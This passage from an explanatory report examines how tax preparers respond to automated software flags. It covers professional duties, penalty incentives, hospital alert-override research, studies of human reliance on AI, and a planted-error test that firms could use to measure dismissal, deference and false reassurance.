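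The Tax Court has occasionally excused a mistake. In *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), a taxpayer made one error when entering figures from a Schedule K-1 into his tax software, and the court cancelled the penalty because he had tried in good faith to get the return right. The case was decided under a simplified procedure for small cases and sets no precedent. It suggests that the court considers how much care the taxpayer took, and that using software is only part of taking care.

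Taxpayers who hire a professional have a better defence than those who buy a program. They can often avoid the penalty if they gave a competent adviser complete information and followed the advice in good faith. *Woodsum v. Commissioner* (2011) shows a limit to this defence. The client gave his preparer more than 160 information forms, and the preparer left about $3.4 million of income off the return. The court upheld the client's penalty because a clerical omission isn't advice and he hadn't reviewed the return properly. Software that compares a return with its source documents is designed to catch such omissions, but the decision didn't depend on an automated flag.

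None of these decisions concerns a professional who overrode a warning, and no reported decision seems to. Such a case would be unlikely to reach the Tax Court, since preparers who contest a penalty generally sue in other federal courts. Negligence claims by clients often settle privately. The better-known cases about professionals and AI involve the opposite mistake of accepting too much from a tool. In *Gauthier v. Goodyear*, a 2024 Texas case that The Tax Adviser cites, a court filing contained material that a chatbot had made up. OPR mentions similar sanctions against lawyers in its alert.

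### Whether a flag triggers the duty to inquire

Neither Circular 230 nor the alert settles whether a flag makes information "appear" incorrect. The answers below are inferences from the wording of the rules.

A practitioner's duty of inquiry depends on the information she holds, and a software flag draws attention to that information. If the wages on a return differ from those on the client's W-2, she has to inquire whether or not the software flags the difference. A flag makes it harder for her to claim that she didn't notice.

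An anomaly flag is weaker evidence that a figure is incorrect. Bank interest that rose from £20 to £23 would not ordinarily appear incorrect, although IRIS's threshold would flag it. The American consultant's meals, at five times the benchmark share, look odd enough to justify a question. Reading her diary might be a reasonable inquiry, and a preparer who read it while drafting the return has already made that inquiry.

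At the invented firm's louder setting, 14 per cent of flagged items are wrong, compared with 1 per cent of all items, so a flagged item is 14 times as likely to be wrong as an average one. The rule sets no probability threshold for when an item appears incorrect, though a preparer could argue that a flag with a six in seven chance of being false doesn't meet it. A regulator would probably care more about how much tax was at stake and how easily the preparer could have checked than about this probability.

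By the same logic, the absence of a flag gives a practitioner little protection. The software gave no warning about the British landlord's mortgage interest, but an American preparer who had papers showing a similar error would have the same duty to inquire with or without a flag.

When a firm switches off a whole category of messages, its preparers can't ignore messages they never see, but the person who turned them off can be asked why. A firm with a written reason, such as a sample showing that the messages were almost always false, would be better placed under section 10.36 than one that turned them off because they were annoying.

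### Whether a recorded dismissal helps or hurts

The effect of a record probably depends on what it contains. The table is again inference.

| What the file shows | Likely effect on the signer if the entry proves wrong |
|---|---|
| Flag closed, with a reason and the document that supports it | Helps, because she can show a reasonable inquiry |
| Flag marked as reviewed, with no reason | Hurts, because it shows that someone at the firm saw the warning but not that anyone checked |
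| Flag still open when the return was filed | Hurts for the same reason, and suggests that nobody looked |
| A reason describing a check that never took place | Hurts most, because carelessness now looks like dishonesty |

The Treasury regulation on preparer penalties supports the first row. It lets a preparer avoid the penalty for an unreasonable position if she had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. One factor is whether she followed a normal office practice that promotes accuracy. The regulation's examples include checklists, a review of the prior year's return and review procedures. A preparer who can produce a note reading "transfer form and charity's letter on file" has evidence that she followed such a practice. The defence fails if there is a pattern of errors, so a long series of identical notes beside similar mistakes would count against her.

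A single button that marks a whole list as reviewed, like the one in SurePrep's comparison, quickly creates review records that give no reasons. A firm with such records may be worse off than a firm with none, at least in a dispute over one item. But destroying or avoiding records is a poor solution, because a preparer without any can't show that she checked.

If writing a note on each flag took one minute, the invented firm would spend about 48 hours on notes for its 2,875 flags, in addition to the time spent on the checks. With the quieter setting, which produces 795 flags, the notes would take about 13 hours. Software that requires a reason only when the sum at stake exceeds a set amount would reduce this further.

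### Werfel's register of preparer risks

Werfel's register for preparers describes 15 risks, each with a scenario and suggested controls. The Tax Adviser article that introduces it arranges them in five layers: technical, practice, legal and regulatory, business, and workforce and strategic. An error in a lower layer causes more harm as it moves up. If the AI invents a deduction, the firm has a technical problem. This becomes a practice problem if a junior accepts the deduction unchecked, and a legal one once the return is filed. Werfel considers the practice layer the most effective place to stop the error, through independent verification.

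Three of the entries correspond closely to the effects of flags on reviewers:

| Risk | Werfel's scenario | Controls include |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | A junior accepts a confident, well-worded recommendation, and the client treats it as settled | Human validation, explanations linked to sources, escalation of uncertain positions |
| Control dilution | Returns arrive faster, and partners spend less time on each although the review procedure hasn't changed | Spot checks scaled to volume, workload limits, sign-off that requires analysis |
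| Skill erosion | After three years with a research tool, juniors can't analyse a new partnership issue without it | Training in tax law itself, a yearly test of whether staff can work without the tool |

Werfel applies the register to a hypothetical firm that wants a tool to extract documents, suggest deductions and draft tax positions. He scores eight of the 15 risks as high, including these three, and none as low. He based the scores on his own judgement, informed by a literature review, conversations in the profession and his experience, rather than on incident counts.

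Under Werfel's controls, the firm logs every AI suggestion and whether the preparer accepted, modified or rejected it, with the reason for any override, and keeps the log for seven years. It first uses the tool only for research and summaries, then adds deduction suggestions and finally drafted positions, each after the tool has met set conditions. The firm reviews any preparer who overrides fewer than 5 per cent of suggestions, because Werfel sees such a low rate as a sign of rubber-stamping.

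That 5 per cent floor is in tension with his requirement that, for the stage at which the tool suggests deductions, the error rate has stayed at or below 2 per cent for 60 days. Suppose a preparer checks 200 suggestions and four are wrong. If she rejects only those four, her override rate is 2 per cent and she faces a review even though she caught every error. To reach 5 per cent she would have to override ten, six of them correct. She may have other good reasons to reject a suggestion, such as a client without receipts, so the conditions can coexist. But a preparer could also avoid the review by turning down deductions that her clients are entitled to.

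### The missing entry

No entry in the register covers a preparer who ignores warnings because earlier ones were false. The entries on over-trust and "failure of professional judgment" both describe people who accept too much. The entry on control dilution is the closest, since false flags add to the workload, but its scenario is about the number of returns.

The override log wouldn't reveal the problem either. The register sets a minimum override rate but no maximum, so a preparer who dismissed every suggestion would pass. A high override rate is normal for error flags. At the louder setting of the invented software, a perfect reviewer would close 86 per cent of flags, only 14 percentage points fewer than a reviewer who closed them all unread. At the quieter setting, a perfect reviewer would close 62 per cent. A single maximum for every tool therefore can't separate careful reviewers from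 careless ones, and the firm has to know the precision of its own flags before setting one.

Werfel also asks firms to review any AI-suggested position that the IRS disallows, along with similar positions from the past 12 months. This would seldom reveal a dismissed error flag, because the IRS audits few returns and the rule covers positions the AI suggested, not ones it flagged.

The omission can reasonably be defended, because Werfel's case study concerns a tool that proposes entries, and an unread proposal does little harm to the return. He also presents the register as a starting point for the profession to improve. But firms already use AI that questions entries, and auditors in experiments became less sceptical as false positives rose. A firm that adopted the register as a complete checklist would monitor whether staff trusted the software too much, but not whether they had begun to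 ignore its warnings.

### Whether the rules reward giving way

The penalty for a preparer who takes an unreasonable position applies only when the return understates the tax. It is the greater of $1,000 or half the preparer's fee for the return. No equivalent penalty applies to a preparer who deletes a lawful deduction. Nearly all the errors in Werfel's scenarios also understate the tax, such as claiming a deduction that the IRS disallows. One exception is a misread wage statement that overstates a client's taxable wages.

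Suppose the preparer of the consultant's return guesses that the $4,500 meals deduction has a 5 per cent chance of being audited, and that an audit has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a $1,000 penalty for her. Her expected cost of keeping the deduction is $5. Deleting it costs her nothing and saves a ten-minute check, but the client loses $1,372. A preparer who considered only her own money would delete it. A rule that made her write a reason for each dismissed flag, but not for each changed entry, would strengthen her incentive to delete it. Werfel's log avoids this because it records acceptances as well as rejections.

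The argument against such caution is that the rules do not require it. Due diligence covers errors that overstate tax as well as those that understate it. Under the AICPA's standard, tools should support a member's judgement, not replace it, and a preparer who obeys a flag without checking it has let the tool replace hers. She also does not need to be certain of a claim to keep it. For a federal return, the AICPA generally asks her to believe in good faith that the position has at least a realistic possibility of success if challenged, and to meet any higher standard the tax authority sets. If a position is doubtful but has a reasonable basis, adequate disclosure on the return can protect her from the penalty. The National Law Review reports that the IRS updated its guidance on adequate disclosure in February 2026. The consultant's meals claim does not need disclosure, because her receipts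 and diary meet every condition.

Preparers also face commercial pressure to keep deductions, because clients like low tax bills. Most of the chain-office preparers whom GAO investigators visited overstated the refund, which doesn't suggest that the trade gives up deductions too easily. Checking the diary also protects both the preparer and the client, since the same note defends the preparer and supports the deduction.

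The rules as written don't reward deferring to a flag, but enforcement is uneven because people who overpay tax seldom complain. This matters most for junior staff, who may know the penalties better than they know the client, and who resemble the novices who became more cautious when software warned them of an audit. No study has measured whether fear of penalties makes professionals drop correct claims after a flag.

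## Remedies, and how a firm can test them

Hospitals, unlike tax firms, have records of how professionals respond to automated warnings. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the software may warn her of an interaction with another drug, an allergy on file, or an unusual dose. She can change the order or override the warning and go ahead as planned, and the software can log her choice. Researchers have studied such overrides since at least 2000, and some have tested remedies with doctors at work.

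A doctor who overrides a warning after checking the patient's notes and deciding that it doesn't apply hasn't dismissed it, because the warning was meant to prompt that check.

### How often doctors override drug warnings

Doctors override about 80 per cent of drug-interaction warnings (95 per cent confidence interval 73 to 87 per cent), according to a review of 44 studies that has not yet been peer reviewed, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025).

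In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies covering more kinds of warning. In most of them, pharmacists or doctors checked patients' notes afterwards and judged whether the overrides had been right. The ranges show the lowest and highest results from individual studies.

| Type of warning | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
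|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Doctors override allergy and kidney warnings at similarly high rates, but they are usually right to override the allergy warnings and often wrong to override the kidney ones, so an override rate is a poor measure of whether doctors are careless. Each study also used its own definition of an appropriate override, which probably accounts for some of the spread in results. Five of the 23 studies looked at harm to patients, and all five found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

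Even doctors who often override warnings may be right most of the time. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of American primary care, examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 68 per cent of the overrides appropriate.

The reasons doctors give for overriding warnings aren't much help either. The most common ones in Poly and colleagues' review were "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before". O'Sullivan and colleagues found that "will monitor" gave little insight into whether doctors were tired of warnings. In tax software, a reason such as "reviewed" would be just as uninformative.

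Doctors who override a drug warning because the patient "tolerated" the drug before are reasoning much like reviewers who dismiss a tax flag because the entry is the "same as last year". *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 60 per cent of the warnings about patients who had taken such painkillers before, but 4 per cent of the others. Some of those overrides were probably sensible, since taking a drug safely once is evidence that the patient can take it again. A tax entry may go through every year, as the landlord's mortgage interest did, without anybody checking it, so its acceptance last year is much weaker evidence that it is correct.

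A firm can use the same method to find its own error rate. At the end of a season, it could draw 100 closed flags at random and have someone other than the original reviewer check each one against the client's papers. If ten were real errors, the firm could estimate that roughly 6 to 17 per cent of its closed flags had been wrongly closed. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, recommends tracking response times, the reasons given and later safety as well as the override rate. In tax software, the equivalents would be how long the flag was open on screen, which document the reviewer cited, and whether anyone later amended the return.

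This audit shows when reviewers dismiss flags, but not when they defer to wrong ones. If a doctor withdraws a good drug because of a false warning, the log records that the doctor accepted the warning, and most override studies don't measure whether acceptances were right.

### Removing and ranking warnings

Hospitals have tried to reduce overrides by showing fewer warnings. The best evidence that this can work comes from a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, where the software began to warn only about drug combinations that are dangerous in intensive care. Among 9,887 patients, high-risk combinations fell from 35.6 to 26.2 per 1,000 doses given. After adjustment for differences between patients and units, the fall was 12 per cent (confidence interval 5 to 18 per cent).

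Only five of the nine units had interaction warnings before the trial. The result therefore combines the effect of shortening a noisy list with the effect of introducing a short one. Only the first effect is relevant to a tax firm that already has too many flags.

A university hospital in Japan removed two kinds of prescription warning, about 13,000 a month. One warned that a drug was powerful, and the other that the hospital would be paid less for a prescription of seven or more drugs. Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) report in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* that prescriptions of powerful drugs drifted down afterwards, but the share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, a statistically significant rise (p = 0.01). Their abstract nevertheless says that the removal didn't significantly change prescribing.

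The rise is small, and the hospital saw no harm from it. But the second warning seems to have been working, even though it was one of the doctors' least favourite. Unpopularity is therefore a poor guide to which flags a firm should switch off. Of the 150 prescribing doctors who answered the hospital's survey, 81 per cent thought there were too many warnings and 55 per cent admitted sometimes dismissing them unread, yet 39 per cent said a warning had helped them prevent a serious error.

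Shorter lists also make acceptance rates look better without any change in behaviour. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) describes a medical centre where doctors received 48 warnings per admission, 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant. After a redesign, warnings fell by 75 per cent and doctors accepted a larger share of them. If the centre removed only insignificant warnings, the significant share rose from 8 to 32 per cent, so the acceptance rate would have risen even if doctors treated every significant warning as before. A firm therefore has to count the errors that reviewers correct to show that a cut has helped.

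Software that learns from past prescriptions can also produce short lists of warnings. The system in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) warned about 2.28 per cent of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 57 per cent of the warnings. The study had no comparison group, and the acceptance rate doesn't prove that the warnings were right or measure how many errors the system missed.

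The evidence for ranking is weaker. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, reports that tiered warnings, compulsory reasons for overriding serious warnings, and software that suppresses warnings have each proved feasible at single sites. The hospitals managed to run these systems, but that does not show that patients were safer.

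### Warnings that change behaviour more than results

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviews 69 studies of drug warnings, of which 58 found that the warnings improved prescribing. Those 58 included 50 of the 56 non-randomised studies but only eight of the 13 randomised ones, and most of the studies failed the reviewers' quality criteria.

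The benefit to patients is less certain. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight of the better studies, with 43,413 patients. Interaction warnings modestly changed what doctors prescribed, but the harmful interactions they targeted did not fall significantly. The confidence interval runs from a 44 per cent fall in the odds of harm to a 34 per cent rise.

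One trial in Bell and colleagues' review shows that a warning can reduce the behaviour it targets and still have unwanted effects. It tested an alert meant to prevent doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. The alert was close to a "hard stop", meaning that doctors could hardly proceed past it. Doctors prescribed the pair less often, but some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late, and some doctors stopped the warfarin by mistake. The researchers ended the trial early, although Bell and colleagues did not class the consequences as detrimental.

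A red error that blocks electronic filing is a hard stop, and it suits returns that can't be right, such as one missing a required form. If a firm extended the block to unusual deductions, the quickest way for a hurried preparer to get past it might be to delete the deduction.

### Judging first, explanations and confidence

Other remedies keep the flags the same but change how people see them. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested these mostly with members of the public on short tasks, so the results are suggestive at best for tax professionals.

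Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to choose ingredients that would make meals lower in carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation straight away. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. Taken together, these last three designs reduced the number of people who accepted wrong suggestions. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and the designs helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than those who don't.

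Judging first can also make people ignore good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Deciding first did not make them slower.

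The radiologists are the more relevant group for a tax firm, because they were professionals doing their own work. If reviewers behaved the same way, reading the return before opening the flags would reduce deference and false reassurance but increase dismissal. A reviewer who has just decided that the meals deduction is fine will be reluctant to reopen the question. A firm could limit this by asking her to note what she has checked and what she expects to see, but not yet whether each item is right.

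Explanations have a mixed record too. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) found that explanations helped when they made the answer easier to check. Participants had to find the way out of a maze, where a good explanation lets someone trace the route quickly.

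Both results can hold for tax flags. A reviewer can verify "Box 1 of the W-2 shows $61,400 and the return shows $64,100" in seconds. A warning that an officer's pay looks low sounds equally reasonable, but the reviewer can't confirm it from the return alone. In Senegal, explanations didn't clearly help inspectors recover more tax, and some inspectors received only a list of risks.

Showing the software's confidence may help people decide when to trust it. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, participants predicted whether a person's income was above $50,000. Those who saw the AI's confidence followed it more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but their decisions were no more accurate overall. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people need knowledge the AI lacks to correct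 it. A tax reviewer who knows the client has such knowledge more often than a stranger guessing incomes. Still, the bookkeepers who tended to accept their software's doubtful suggestions could see its confidence scores.

### Fewer false matches, but harder ones

A firm that raises its software's response threshold gets fewer false positives, but those that remain may look more like real errors. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in face recognition in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. They used four commercial programs that compare two photographs and report a match if the similarity score passes a threshold. They collected pairs of photographs of different people that the programs had wrongly matched at looser and stricter settings. Then 801 untrained reviewers judged whether each pair showed the same person.

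Reviewers accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches from the loosest setting and 21 per cent of those from the strictest. Their ability to tell genuine matches from false ones, measured as signal detection sensitivity, fell from 1.81 to 1.24. They also rejected a third of the genuine matches, which corresponds to a tax reviewer dismissing a true flag.

Edakoth and colleagues warn designers about the strict settings, but those settings still produce fewer errors in total. In a million comparisons of different people, the loosest setting produces about 1,000 false matches, and reviewers at these rates would accept roughly 90 of them. The strictest setting produces about ten, and reviewers would accept about two. The true numbers may be lower, since the researchers deliberately picked the hardest pairs at each setting.

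In the invented tax firm, a reviewer who defers to 4 per cent of the louder setting's false positives makes 99 new errors. If the reviewer were two and a half times as likely to defer to the quieter setting's false positives, they would defer to 10 per cent of 495 and make about 49 new errors.

The four programs had similar accuracy, but reviewers were almost twice as likely to accept false matches from some as from others. Two tax products with the same hit rate and false alarm rate could also lead to reviews of different quality, and a buyer can't learn this from the vendor's tests of the software alone.

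The reviewers never saw the programs' results, so the study measures how hard the cases were, not how much a program's result influences people. Reviewers at a border or a police station generally know that the system has reported a match, which could make them more likely to accept a false one.

### What reviewers miss when nothing is flagged

Remedies for false reassurance assume that reviewers find errors if they read unflagged items, but a small study of loan staff gives reason for caution. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026), Ren, Shen and colleagues used AI tools to replace the owner's identity in 47 genuine financial documents, including bank statements, payslips and W-2s. They left the amounts alone and knowingly kept some mismatched account and taxpayer numbers. Three experienced underwriters or loan processors then each reviewed one invented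 applicant's file without knowing it contained altered documents.

The three returned 132 judgements, and only 14 (10.6 per cent) contained a concern that traced back to the forgery. Every one of the 14 involved numbers that disagreed:

| What was wrong with the document | Judgements | Reviewer raised a valid concern |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers disagreed within the document | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Numbers disagreed only with another document | 78 | 5 (6%) |
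| No mismatch found | 31 | 0 |

The reviewers had no automated flags, so the study didn't test reliance on software. Its results suggest that software could help most with tedious comparisons, such as checking a taxpayer number across 40 documents, which a program can do easily. Automatic matching could find many of the errors that a reviewer would miss on a second reading, though it can't show that a document is genuine.

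Three people, all working on different files, can't represent a profession. Ren and colleagues work for a company that sells fraud-detection software, so they have an interest in concluding that people need help. There were also no unaltered files, so nobody can calculate a false alarm rate.

The scoring method used by Ren and colleagues is worth copying. Reviewers marked 15 documents as suspicious, but in three of these the supposed problem, such as an account with a zero balance, was also in the genuine original. The researchers compared every stated reason with the actual edits and counted only the matches. A tax firm that counted every suspicion as a detection would overstate how many errors its reviewers catch.

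### When there isn't time to check every flag

Staff can't check everything in a filing season, so the order in which they check is itself a remedy. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated this problem for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps low-income American households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment error rate is 6 per cent or more must pay part of the cost of benefits. Many states will want to check cases before paying benefits but won't have the staff to check them all.

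The simulation used official records of past errors to compare three ways of choosing what to check. A risk score ranks cases by their likelihood of error, and the reviewer then searches each one. AI flags point to particular discrepancies in the case file. In the combined method, reviewers check flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search unflagged cases. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started above the threshold, the combined method brought 26 below it, the risk score 25 and AI flags alone 19. Where the risk score and the combined method both succeeded, the risk score typically cost seven times as much.

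No state has tested this in practice, and the result depends on generous assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI catches 80 per cent of the errors visible in the file, that 80 per cent of its flags are right (its precision), that each flag takes five minutes to check, and that reviewers correct the errors behind 80 per cent of the true flags they check. He tried several alternatives for the other assumptions but did not vary precision separately. On his figures, reviewers would fix about 7.7 errors per hour of checking. At 14 per cent precision, the figure for the invented tax software when set to raise more flags, they would fix about 1.3.

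The simulation also tested a remedy for false reassurance. Under the main method, reviewers search no further in a flagged case, so any unflagged errors in it remain. An alternative method, in which reviewers also searched the unflagged parts of flagged cases, brought all 27 jurisdictions below the threshold, including the District of Columbia, where the main method had narrowly failed. In the other jurisdictions, the alternative usually cost more than the main method.

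Quieter software works better when review time is short. Suppose the invented firm has 200 hours to check flags, at ten minutes each. At the louder setting, reviewers can check 1,200 of the 2,875 flags and, if they take them in random order, find 167 errors. At the quieter setting, they can check all 795 flags in about 133 hours and find 300 errors, leaving 67 hours for unflagged lines. Sorting the louder list by the tax at stake would narrow the gap, since the unchecked flags would be those with the least tax at stake.

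### Side effects of each remedy

Each of these remedies can make another problem worse. The table combines the evidence above with inference about tax review, where no published study has tested any of them.

| Remedy | Should reduce | May increase |
|---|---|---|
| Remove flags that are rarely true | Dismissal and deference | False reassurance, because silence seems more trustworthy |
| Rank flags by the tax at stake | Dismissal of costly flags | Dismissal of small flags that recur across many clients |
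| Require a written reason to close a flag | Dismissal | Deference, if changing the entry needs no reason |
| Block filing until someone resolves the flag | Dismissal | Deference |
| Read the return before opening the flags | Deference and false reassurance | Dismissal |
| Explain each flag | Dismissal, and deference if the reviewer can check the explanation | Deference, if it only sounds convincing |
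| Show the software's confidence | Deference to doubtful flags | Dismissal of doubtful flags on large sums |
| Match the return to source documents automatically | Harm from false reassurance, because fewer errors go unflagged | False reassurance about documents missing from the file |
| Set aside time for unflagged lines | False reassurance | Dismissal, if it leaves less time for flags |
| Reward fruitless checks, or let reviewers choose their own settings | Dismissal | Time spent on worthless flags |

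Some remedies offset each other's drawbacks. A firm that removes its least useful flags could spend the hours saved reviewing unflagged lines, and one that requires a reason for closing a flag could also log changed entries, as Werfel suggests.

### A test with planted errors

A firm can find out which problem it has by planting errors in copies of old returns and seeing which errors its reviewers find. The design below suits a firm with ten reviewers. The results shown are invented.

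1. Take 20 returns from earlier years, have a senior person check them thoroughly, and remove the clients' names. Put the copies in a version of the software that can't file anything.
2. Plant 60 errors, between one and five per return. Use mistakes that the firm has actually made, including some that repeat last year's figure. Run the software and adjust the selection until it flags 30 of the errors and misses 30.
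3. Leave the software's false positives in place. Add a few correct but odd entries, such as the gift of shares, with the supporting documents in the file.
4. Have every reviewer check all 20 returns, ten with the flags visible and ten with them hidden. Give half the reviewers the opposite ten, so that each return is reviewed equally often in both conditions and no reviewer sees a return twice.
5. Count an error as found only if the reviewer identifies it, and record every change to an entry that was correct.

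Each reviewer meets 15 unflagged errors with flags visible and 15 with flags hidden, on average, so ten reviewers provide 150 observations in each condition. The flagged errors provide another 150. Suppose the results are these:

| | Flags hidden | Flags visible |
|---|---|---|
| Found, among errors the software flags | 60% | 85% |
| Found, among errors the software misses | 60% | 44% |
| Changed wrongly, among correct items with a false flag | 1% | 4% |

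The first row shows that flags help reviewers catch the errors they mark, although reviewers still let 15 per cent of those errors through by dismissing or misjudging the flag. The 16-point fall in the second row measures false reassurance, and the rise in the third measures deference.

Whether the software helps overall depends on its hit rate, which the test has fixed artificially at 50 per cent. If h is the real hit rate, reviewers with flags find this share of all errors:

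share found = 0.85h + 0.44(1 − h)

When the software flags 80 per cent of errors (its hit rate), reviewers using it find 77 per cent, compared with 60 per cent on their own. Below a hit rate of 39 per cent, they would find more errors without it. To estimate the real hit rate, the firm can put 100 errors that it corrected in past years back into the returns, chosen without regard to whether the software flags them, and run the software once. If it flags 80, the hit rate is probably between 71 and 87 per cent. This test takes none of the reviewers' time, but it leaves out errors that nobody found, which may be the ones the software misses too.

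### How many errors are enough

A smaller test can easily mislead. Suppose a firm has 50 observations of unflagged errors in each condition, and reviewers find 30 with the flags hidden and 22 with them visible. That is a fall from 60 to 44 per cent, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 11 times in 100 if flags made no difference. The confidence interval for the change runs from a 35-point fall to a 3-point rise.

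Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect that really exists. With 50 observations per condition, the power to detect a true fall from 60 to 44 per cent is only about 36 per cent, so nearly two firms in three with this problem would conclude that they had no clear evidence of it. The usual target is 80 per cent. The number needed in each condition is roughly:

n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)))² ÷ (p − q)²

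p and q are the two detection rates, and m is their average. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent.

| Fall in detection | Observations needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| 60% to 30% | 42 |
| 60% to 44% | 152 |
| 60% to 50% | 387 |

The design with ten reviewers just about reaches the middle row. However, the formula assumes that all observations are independent, and 150 observations of 30 planted errors provide less information than observations of 150 different errors, because flags may affect some reviewers and some errors more than others. Comparing results with and without flags for each reviewer and each error removes part of this problem. A statistician can allow for the rest, and 150 is best treated as a minimum.

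Deference takes longer to measure because it is rare. If a typical return has 50 items and the software flags 5 per cent of the correct ones, the reviewers together make about 235 decisions on false positives in each condition. If they wrongly changed 4 per cent of these items in one condition and 1 per cent in the other, that would be about nine changes against two, which is suggestive but could still be chance (p is about 0.06). The unusual but correct entries help because they give reviewers more opportunities to defer.

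The whole test takes 200 reviews of about an hour each. At £90 an hour, the rate implied by a ten-minute check at £15, it costs £18,000. A sole practitioner can't run it, but several small firms could pool their reviewers, or a professional body could prepare the returns once for all of them. A smaller firm can still restore its past errors to measure the hit rate and reopen 100 closed flags.

Reviewers who know that errors have been planted will look harder than usual. The firm should tell staff that it runs such tests, but the copies work best mixed in with real work during the busy season, when reviewers are as tired as they normally are. Three errors per return is also about six times the invented firm's normal rate, which may make reviewers suspicious. At the normal rate of one error every two returns, the firm would need 120 returns to plant the same 60 errors.

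To test a remedy, the firm repeats the exercise on new returns and compares reviewers' results with the current flags and the changed ones. Suppose reading the return first raises detection of unflagged errors from 44 to 55 per cent but lowers detection of flagged ones from 85 to 80. If the software flags 80 per cent of errors, reviewers then find 75 per cent of all errors instead of 77. If it flags only 50 per cent, they find more errors overall, and the remedy is worth having. These differences are smaller than 16 points, so confirming them would take several hundred observations per condition.
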